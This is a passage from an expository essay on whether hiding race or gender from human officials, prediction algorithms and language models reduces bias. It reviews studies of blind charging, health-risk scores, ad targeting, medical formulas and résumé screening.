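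Some bias may therefore remain for a blind panel to correct. But the panel sees a case only after an investigator has decided that removal may be necessary, and it may seldom disagree with the investigator. *Flying blind* (Cohen, 2024) describes a one-year pilot in West Los Angeles in which a blind panel reviewed the cases of 21 children and approved removal for all but two, whose situations had stabilised in the meantime. The office skipped the panel for another 25 children.

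*Beyond Blind Removal*, the UCLA Pritzker Center's official evaluation of the pilot, reports that Black children remained over-represented among removals in both participating offices. Cohen points out that the numbers were tiny, there was no comparison office, and other reforms were under way, so the pilot is weak evidence for or against blinding.

### When an earlier official wrote the file

Blinding prosecutors leaves the effects of biased policing in place. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups commit the same minor offence, and police arrest 100 from group A and 200 from group B. Prosecutors who can see the group charge 50% of those arrested from A and 55% of those from B, or 50 and 110 people. If blinding lowers the rate for B to 50%, they charge 100 people from B and still 50 from A. This removes the prosecutors' bias, but offenders from B are still twice as likely to be charged.

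Public defenders object that California's law doesn't address disparities in arrests. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases prosecutors review still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods that are mostly Black and brown. Chohlas-Wood agrees that blind charging won't fix disparities in arrests. Some public defenders would prefer prosecutors to consider race as a reason for leniency, which they can't do in a blind review.

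Prosecutors can correct some of the police's bias without knowing anyone's race. If officers arrest people from group B on weaker evidence, an even-handed prosecutor will drop more of those cases. This doesn't work if the extra arrests come from heavier patrols and are just as well supported, or if the officer's wording makes the evidence look stronger than it was, for example by describing one man as "agitated" and another as "upset". The redaction software leaves both words in, and the prosecutor can't tell that the officer used different words for different groups.

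In child protection the author of the file has even more influence, because the caseworker investigates the family, proposes the removal, decides what to tell the panel and redacts the file. Child Welfare Monitor raises the concern that blind panels give a biased investigator more influence, since the panel has less information with which to question the account. A second caseworker could prepare the summary, but would still depend on notes from the first, who cannot investigate the family without seeing who they are.

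Hiding race can also block help that depends on knowing it. One of the Los Angeles offices ran a programme to support Black families before a removal became necessary. According to Cohen, staff couldn't refer children to it during the blind process, and had to wait until after the removal the programme was meant to prevent.

Blinding might do more at an earlier stage, when screeners who answer child abuse hotlines decide which reports to investigate. They haven't met the family, so a colleague could take the call and pass on the allegations without the name, race or address, though someone would still have to check for previous reports. This wouldn't correct bias in who gets reported in the first place. Before choosing where to put a blind step, an agency would need to know how much each group of officials contributes to the gap. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues,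 2023) develops methods to estimate this for screeners and investigators.

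## Prediction algorithms that are not given the attribute

It is easier to hide race from a prediction algorithm than from a caseworker who meets people in person, because programmers can delete the race column from the algorithm's data. Yang and Dobbie (2020) write in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* that all commonly used predictive algorithms exclude race, and that many also exclude correlates of race such as employment and education.

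The table also has a column for the outcome that the algorithm learns to predict, which programmers call the label. Deleting race doesn't change the label, so if the label is biased, a blind algorithm will learn to reproduce the bias.

### A health score that predicted spending

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

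The software didn't receive patients' race. It used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised Black patients' share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

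Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Adding race to the inputs would therefore have changed the predictions very little.

The problem was label bias, because spending is a skewed measure of need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty can make it hard to get to a doctor even with insurance, and mistrust or discrimination may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

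The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only the label each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
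| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although the model still wasn't given anyone's race. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients with a given score fell by 84%.

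Even a label based on illness can miss some need. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so a count of diagnoses probably understates how sick they are.

Doctors had a chance to correct the software's bias, because the hospital asked them to consider any patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who finally enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. The doctors had access to far more information about their patients than the software used, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

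### Facebook's advertising audiences

Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of people, such as past customers, and finds other users who resemble them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. In the 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to build a separate version of this tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender, postcode, school, relationship status, or religious and political views.

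*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) tested both versions with lists of 10,000 voters whose gender was known from public records, and showed each resulting audience the same ad for Google's search engine.

| List the researchers uploaded | Audience from the ordinary tool | Audience from the blind tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
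| Men only | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

Switching from the list of women to the list of men raised the share of men in the audience by about 95 percentage points with the ordinary tool and 86 with the blind one, so about nine tenths of the skew remained. Similarly, a list of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 with both tools.

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers measured how much each audience overlapped with large lists of Black and White voters in North Carolina. From a list of Black voters, the blind tool produced an audience that included 62% of the large Black list and 12% of the large White one. The ordinary tool's figures were 61% and 16%. Most members of these audiences were on neither large list, so this evidence is only suggestive.

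Blinding did so little here partly because Facebook has an enormous number of proxies, and partly because the tool was meant to find people who resemble those on a list. If everyone on the list is a woman, any difference between women's and men's online behaviour helps with that, so a well-made tool will use it. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore don't accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking the settlement.

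An employer who relied on it could still have got a skewed pool of applicants. When the researchers uploaded addresses of Facebook employees and advertised jobs to the resulting audience, 88% of the people who saw the ad were men, compared with 54% when they uploaded a list of random Americans.

More skew arose after the tool had built the audience, because Facebook uses a second algorithm to predict which members will respond to a particular ad, and blinding the tool did not correct the skew from that algorithm. When the researchers used one roughly balanced audience, an ad for supermarket jobs went to 72% women and an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence went to 66% men.

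The tool didn't last. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Facebook's parent company stopped using it for housing ads under a settlement in June 2022. Meta also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which works quite differently:

1. It takes users' gender from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.
2. It compares the mix of people who have seen an ad with the mix of people who were eligible to see it.
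3. If men, for example, have seen too much of an ad, it adjusts the bids that decide which ad a user sees, so that the ad reaches fewer men or more women.

The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives the measured imbalance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the attributes directly.

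Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the same ads with and without the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The racial mix was off by more than 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, and by less than 10% in all of them with it. But with the system, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In several comparisons, the audience became more balanced while fewer people in both groups saw the ad.

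The correction was also much weaker where no settlement required it. Without the system, an ad for a hair product reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. When the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, the figure was about 43%, close to their estimate of the Black share of the eligible audience. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was still 55% to 60%. Imana and colleagues think the higher costs were avoidable, because their own method of splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system.

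### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a famous example of bias in a model, but there is little public evidence about it, and that comes mainly from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team in Edinburgh began building programs in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

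Most of those résumés, collected over ten years, came from men. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave more weight to verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Ordinary technical skills had little weight because nearly every applicant listed them.

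Amazon changed the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral, but its staff couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. That worry was reasonable, since Parasurama and Sedoc's classifier could still predict gender from résumés after they deleted the 1,000 most revealing words.

Dastin doesn't say whether the models ever received gender as an input, or how much the bias lowered women's scores. The case therefore can't show how much blinding would have helped.

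The project failed partly because of bias, but also because the models often recommended unqualified people and their results seemed almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Dropping the attribute in four public programmes

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) tests the removal of a sensitive attribute from models for four real problems. This gives a fairer picture of how often blinding works than famous failures can. In each problem, help was limited and the model had to pick the cases that needed it most.

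| Problem | What the model predicted | Attribute removed | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Kansas | A return to jail within a year | Race | Somewhat worse |
| Housing inspections in San Jose | A safety violation within a year | Median income | None |
| School support in El Salvador | A pupil dropping out | Being old for one's grade | Somewhat better |
| Crowdfunding for American classrooms | A project failing to raise its money | Poverty level | Somewhat better |

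Lamba and colleagues measured fairness by recall, the share of people or projects needing help that the model picked. Before they tried any remedy, recall differed between groups by 30% to 100%. Removing the attribute never closed the gap completely, and in El Salvador it also made the model moderately less accurate.

The results vary partly because the attributes differ. Being old for one's grade may be a direct reason for leaving school, so a model without that attribute lacks useful information. San Jose's model had 1,657 features, including house prices and census data, which could easily stand in for income. Only the Kansas model involved race, and one result is not enough to show what usually happens when a programmer removes race.

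The remedy that worked in all four settings was a separate cut-off for each group. The researchers compared the share of each group's need that a model had identified, then moved places from one group to the other until the shares matched. The total number of places stayed the same, and accuracy stayed roughly the same.

These results also depend on the label. A return to jail reflects police decisions as well as a person's behaviour, and equal recall for a biased label may not mean equal recall for actual need.

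### Race in college admissions and bail

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a wish for fairness should change how people use a prediction, but not the prediction itself. A college that wants more Black students should predict everyone's performance as accurately as possible, using race if it helps, and then set different cut-offs by race. In their admissions data, including race could improve both equity and efficiency, so that a college could admit more Black students without accepting weaker performance.

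Knowing race can help a college choose among Black applicants, even though they all have the same race, if the same feature predicts performance differently in each racial group. Suppose coaching has inflated test scores in group A, so that a test point predicts half a point of later performance there but a full point in group B, while a grade point predicts a full point in both. If most past students came from A, a blind model will count a test point as about half a point for all applicants, including those from B.

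| Applicant from group B | Grades | Test | Later performance | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 80 | 140 | 100 |
| Second | 75 | 60 | 135 | 105 |

The blind model ranks the second applicant higher, although the first would do better. A college that reserved places for group B but ranked its members with this model would choose the wrong person. But American colleges can't simply use a group-aware model, because the US Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions.

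Yang and Dobbie look for a way around this kind of legal obstacle. They studied the New York City pretrial system, in which judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. They distinguish the direct effect of race, which occurs when a model uses race as an input, from proxy effects, which occur when other inputs substitute for it. Removing every input that correlates with race isn't practical, because nearly all the useful ones do.

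They propose two alternatives. One is to train the model with race included, so that other inputs don't act as proxies for it, and then give everyone the same value for race when making predictions. The other is to train the model only on White defendants and apply it to everybody. With either method, the algorithm would have detained substantially fewer Black defendants than with the usual blind approach.

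In the insurance example from the theory section, a blind model still passed on one point of the managers' five-point penalty against group B. If the insurer includes group membership when training the model and then treats everyone as halfway between A and B, everyone loses 2.5 points and the unfair gap disappears. Training only on group A also removes the gap, and nobody loses any points.

Neither method would have improved the health-risk score much. Its inputs included past spending, which already reflected unequal care, so race added little to the prediction of future spending and there was almost no separate race effect to remove. The methods can also do harm when the group term corrects for something real, such as years of experience missing from women's application forms.

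### Race in medical formulas

Doctors long used some formulas that explicitly included race. They estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A standard formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The multiplier would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, delaying the start of their waiting time.

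In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that estimates kidney function without using race. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared several versions with direct measurements. The table gives the typical error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
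| Old formula with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting race without refitting the formula gave the largest error for Black patients. Refitting roughly halved that error but made the estimates worse for everyone else. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free formula more accurate and reduced the differences between the groups. As with the application form that asks for total years of experience, better information about what was being assessed reduced the need for a crude proxy.

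Supporters of group-aware formulas argue that a formula should be accurate for the patient it's used on, and that ignoring a real difference between groups can lead to the wrong dose or a missed diagnosis. Critics reply that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's biology. Using a multiplier means treating an average from old studies as a fixed fact about Black bodies, and the result for a patient with one Black and one White parent depends on which box someone ticks.

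The critics' case is stronger for lung function. Older formulas predicted smaller lung volumes for Black patients, so lower readings counted as normal. If poverty or polluted air caused some of that difference, the formulas were classifying some lung damage as normal. Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a race-neutral formula would raise diagnoses of one broad kind of lung impairment by 141% among Black Americans and lower them by 69% among White Americans. The old and new formulas predicted symptoms, later illness and death about equally well, so including race had done little to improve accuracy.

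An accuracy test can settle such a dispute only if it uses a trustworthy outcome. Directly measured kidney function is a good outcome, but a patient's lung function compared with the average for their race is not, because that average may already reflect the harm that doctors are trying to detect.

### Networks that work out the attribute for themselves

Some developers train a model to select people from each group at the same rate, but don't give it the attribute when it makes decisions. They may then call the model blind. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether such models are blind, using neural networks that classify photographs of celebrities, for example as smiling or attractive.

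During training, the researchers penalised the networks for selecting one group more often than another, using twelve penalty strengths for each of 72 combinations of a task and an attribute. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to guess the attribute from the network's last internal layer. Stronger penalties went with more accurate guesses in 71 of the 72 combinations, and 62 of these relationships were statistically significant. When the task was to predict attractiveness, the classifier's accuracy at guessing gender rose from about 90% to as much as 98%.

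This is expected in theory, because a blind rule has to rely on leakage to even out selection rates. Lohaus and colleagues also built a network that used gender openly. It predicted attractiveness and gender separately, and its final score was a weighted sum of the two predictions. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the supposedly blind network. The researchers could also identify people who would have received a different decision if they had appeared to be of the other gender.

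They conclude that such training amounts to disparate treatment and is probably unlawful in many situations in the United States. A 1991 law, for instance, forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. European law is more permissive of such corrections. Courts may not accept that an internal layer is comparable to an explicit cut-off, but a developer can't rebut the comparison just by showing that the attribute is not among the inputs.

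The experiment used photographs, which usually make gender obvious. A network trained on a short table with weak proxies would have much less information about gender. The finding also doesn't cover methods that train a network to erase the attribute from its internal layers, though Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets showed that such erasure can fail. The networks here weren't blind to gender, because they used it to even out selection rates, though the developer may have wanted exactly that.

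## Language models judging redacted text

The algorithms in the last section learned from tables of past cases. A language model doesn't need such a table. An employer can give it a job advert and a résumé and ask for a score. Bias is fairly easy to test for because the same model can judge many versions of a résumé without retaining the earlier ones. Researchers keep the qualifications identical, change a cue such as a name or a hobby, and compare the results. The model either scores each résumé separately or chooses between two.

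These tests can show whether a cue changes the model's verdict, which recovery tests such as the German study of AI-written résumés cannot do. If the verdict does change, the model may be giving weight to the cue itself rather than to the group it suggests.

### Nameless résumés in Singapore

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 job adverts from Singapore and had a model write a nameless résumé for each. They made 40 copies of each résumé, for a total of 4,100 including the originals. To each copy they added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One copy might list Mandarin and Hokkien, while another might list mosque volunteering or baking. Every résumé had a minor weakness, so that these cues could raise its score as well as lower it.

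Models and human volunteers could both infer ethnicity and gender from these cues almost perfectly. The table shows one model's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, for different sets of cues. The model is Gemini 3 Flash.

| Cues in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
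| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while activities, volunteering and hobbies revealed gender.

Eighteen models then judged the résumés in two tests:

- In the head-to-head test, a model compared each résumé that had cues with the original that had none, once in each order, and could declare a tie. A fair model would give every group a win rate of 50%.
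- In the scoring test, a model gave each résumé a score from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. A fair model would give all 41 versions the same score, so every group would always reach the top.

On average, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points, and their top-score rates by 6.3. In both tests, Chinese men ranked first most often. Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally did best, and Indian and Malay candidates worst. Men ranked above women in every ethnic group in the scoring test, but Indian and Malay women ranked above men of the same ethnicity in the head-to-head test.

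The models agreed on this order too closely for the agreement to be chance. But they were all given the same cues, and might all rate a robotics club above a dance class, whoever the applicant is. Tan and colleagues therefore gave four models résumés that differed only in the language listed. All four chose the Chinese version most often, although none of the adverts asked for a language. Even this doesn't prove a bias against the other groups, because the models could have favoured Mandarin as a useful skill in a city where three quarters of people are Chinese.

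Asking the models to explain themselves before giving a verdict didn't reliably help. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, to 7.2 points in both tests. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant pattern.

### The same leak with little effect on scores

A study from Australia seems to contradict these results. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. Every version listed English as the only language. Most also had a few sentences about community work and interests that gave strong, medium or faint cues of an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

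Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were strong, but when the cues were faint, accuracy ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 69% for the best. Deleting the languages line therefore doesn't hide ethnicity if the rest of the text suggests it. Tan and colleagues couldn't have discovered this because the languages were the last cue they removed.

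Yet the models hardly used what they could infer. Scores for the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models also recommended every candidate for the shortlist, so their recommendations could not differ between the groups.

In head-to-head comparisons, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when ties were allowed. When they had to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer a résumé with an interests section to one without, even if the section suggested no particular group.

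When the models had to choose between a minority version and an Anglo version, minority versions won 39 times for every 100 Anglo wins, a selection ratio of 0.39. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

Chen and Xiao call this ratio spurious. It does exaggerate how differently the models rated the candidates, since a forced choice turns even a negligible preference into a win. But part of the ratio could reflect a weak preference for Anglo cues, because a habit of picking the first résumé cancels out if each pair appears in both orders. An employer with one vacancy and two equally good finalists would force the same choice on the model. The employer could avoid this by letting the model declare a tie and then drawing lots.

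### How far the two studies disagree

Forced choice can't explain the gaps in Singapore, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties. But the results of the two scoring tests may differ much less than they appear to. Suppose a model gives group A a score of 86 for 30% of jobs and group B a score of 86 for 24%, with every other score an 85. If 86 is always the top score, the top-score rates differ by six percentage points, about as much as in Singapore. The average scores, though, differ by only 0.06 points, well within Chen and Xiao's limit.

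Chen and Xiao also counted top scores, but with only 20 base résumés, a six-point difference would be about one résumé. Their limit of 0.13 applies to an effect that all the minority groups share, so a gain for one group could hide a loss for another.

Whether such a small difference matters depends on how the employer uses the scores. It affects almost nobody if everyone who scores above 70 gets an interview, but it can decide who gets one if the employer interviews only the top scorer.

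The head-to-head results are harder to reconcile. If a model ties at least 94% of the time, no group's win rate can be more than three points from 50%, so a typical gap of 6.5 points is out of reach. There are three likely explanations:

- *Cue strength* probably explains little, because the models in Australia recognised every strong cue. Even if the whole scoring effect had come from the strong cues, a third of the total, it would have been less than 0.4 points.
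- *The type of cue* seems more important. Tan and colleagues varied the languages, which changed the verdicts even without other cues, while Chen and Xiao kept them the same.
- *The choice of models* may also matter, because Tan and colleagues included large commercial models and Chen and Xiao used only small and medium-sized open ones. But neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its bias in Singapore.

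Finding out would require running the same models on both sets of résumés. Until then, deleting languages that a job doesn't require is an easy precaution.

Both studies used invented résumés, and Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical cues. They describe their experiment as a stress test, which can't show how often real applicants are disadvantaged.

### Hiding the name or telling the model to ignore it

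As with human judges, the effect of hiding names depends on which group a model favours. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

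Gao and colleagues think changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023.

Hiding race and gender from these later models would often lower callbacks for Black applicants and women, much as blinding lowered women's chances in the Australian Public Service trial. Swapping the name changed the later models' verdicts in 2% to 15% of pairs, which is more often than the small average gaps would suggest. Some of these changes may be random.

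Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared two remedies in Japanese. They gave five models 60 résumés, pairing each résumé with 12 men's names and 12 women's names in turn. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models rated the same résumé 0.16 points higher on average when it had a woman's name. Telling the models to ignore the name and gender reduced this gap by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

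Removing names with software eliminated almost the whole gap, which was inevitable because the men's and women's versions were then identical. The experiment shows that the software found every name, but it doesn't test whether blinding works when men's and women's résumés differ in other ways, as real ones do. The models also scored the two résumés differently in 17% of pairs even when the text was identical, so some variation has nothing to do with gender.

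The redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse to judge 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name. A neutral pseudonym, which Sah and colleagues proposed for defendants, might prevent these refusals.

Instructions also fail in English once the task becomes more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four warnings against bias, which worked well in a simple test. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all settings, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates or women. The bias remained after they removed Meta's statements about diversity.

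Gao and colleagues gave the models only basic facts about each job, so their test may have understated the bias in real use.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The models' explanations did not reveal these biases. In one setting, the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

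### Dialect

Dialect is harder to redact than a name or a college because it runs through every sentence. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used unpaired tweets. Without mentioning race, they asked models what the writer was like, which job would suit them, and whether a court should convict them of an unspecified crime.

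The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often than speakers of standard English, 68.7% of the time compared with 62.1%. For speakers who had hypothetically committed murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8%. Appalachian English and text with errors didn't produce the same stereotypes, so the bias wasn't simply against non-standard English.

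Training on human feedback made the models' direct statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on this hidden bias. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now out of date, and they judged each case from a single tweet, which no court would do.

Newer models still show the bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English lower on hireability, 14 of them significantly. The drop in ratings for professional tone was more than twice as large. Some of that may reflect how informal the texts sounded, which an employer could reasonably care about in a cover letter.

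In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets in different dialects on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings was usually larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average gap was about 50% larger. One of the three models was a version of Llama, and other versions didn't show this increase consistently. An employer who uses a model to screen applications should probably have it score each one separately, then check whether the ranking changes when it compares them directly.

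Other evidence is weaker. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely ten models were to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or flatmate with various adjectives. Negative words became more likely after sentences in African American English or Nigerian Pidgin, but less likely after standard Nigerian English. These shifts were only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details, such as a liking for red or blue. For a flatmate who wrote in Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, which isn't a coherent stereotype. The experiment also didn't measure the models' decisions.

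Speaking style may affect interview scores too. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared anonymised interview transcripts from India and the UK, and GPT-4o scored the UK candidates higher on all four job-related measures. But the two groups gave different answers, so the gap could partly reflect what they said.

Walia and colleagues would leave a victim's dialect in redacted police reports, because rewriting the reports in standard English to hide it might change their meaning. The dialect could trigger a bias in a language model that read the reports.

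### Deleting race and gender inside the model

If redaction can't remove every clue from the text, an alternative is to hide the attribute inside the model. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, its internal activity. Karvonen and Marks edited this activity while the model read a résumé:

1. They gave the model texts that differed in race or gender and averaged its activity for each group.
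2. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the activity that corresponds to race or gender.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model read a new résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint and left everything at right angles to that direction unchanged.

The edit replaces activity v with v − (v·u − b)u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1 and b is the midpoint. Suppose White candidates average 3 along the race direction and Black candidates average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every candidate's value along that direction to 1. This resembles Yang and Dobbie's proposal to give everyone the same value for race when making predictions, except that the value here is inside the model.

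In four open-weight models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented texts. This suggests the models converted names and colleges into a similar internal signal of race.

On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a percentage point, while the two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. An employer also needs access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models don't usually offer. Karvonen and Marks showed that the edit made decisions more equal, but not that it erased all information about race. A model could still use traces of race in other directions.

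### When awareness of race reduces bias

Another study seems to recommend the opposite. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models for two kinds of bias before and after alignment, the extra training that makes a model helpful and harmless. The direct test measured how far the model agreed with a stereotype about "black" and "white". In the indirect test, the model had to pair these two words with others, such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

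| Test of the 70B model | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues think alignment made the model more likely to treat words such as "black" as colours, so a question about race didn't trigger its safeguards. They examined the internal activity of a smaller version and found that the aligned model represented these words more as colours than the unaligned model did. Replacing this activity with activity from a prompt that was clearly about race lowered the share of negative pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model to process the words as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%.

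These interventions show that the racial reading affects the answers, but the role of the safeguards remains a hypothesis. It is also unclear how much of the measured bias is racial. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the aligned 70B model paired "black" with the negative word 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. The test may mostly measure what English speakers associate with the colour, as in "a black mood". Sun and colleagues count the pairing as bias because a reader could take it as racial.

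Alignment also did not weaken the models' representation of race in general. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the smaller aligned model represented race more strongly than the unaligned one did. With these names, the 70B model gave the anti-Black pairing only 38.5% of the time, so it slightly favored the opposite pairing.

The two studies are therefore more compatible than they look. In both, aligned models that recognised race from names tended to favour Black people. Karvonen and Marks removed this favouritism by removing the signal of race. In Sun and colleagues' word test, the negative association could come from the word "black" itself, even if the model read it as a colour. Recognising race made the model less likely to produce that association.

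Removing a model's internal representation of race should therefore help when the model infers race from a name or a college and that inference sways its decision. It could backfire when the model is biased against something else, such as a dialect, and recognising race reduces that bias. Neither study tested this.

Making models more aware of race isn't a dependable remedy either. Kondapally and colleagues told their models which dialect each tweet was in. This widened the gap for two of the three models in side-by-side ratings, but sometimes narrowed it when the models rated tweets separately.

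## Why checking for bias needs the hidden information

The researchers who tested language models knew which résumés were meant to come from women or from Malay men because they had written the cues themselves. An employer with real applicants knows this only if somebody records it. If an organisation hides an attribute from its judges and doesn't record it elsewhere, it can't find out whether hiding it reduced bias.

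Suppose the insurance company's panel reads 400 redacted files and selects 160 people. The company then gives every applicant a work trial and finds that half could do the job well. The table shows two ways to reach these totals.

| | Everyone | Case 1: women | Case 1: men | Case 2: women | Case 2: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Selected | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 110 |
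| Able to do the job | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Able but rejected | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

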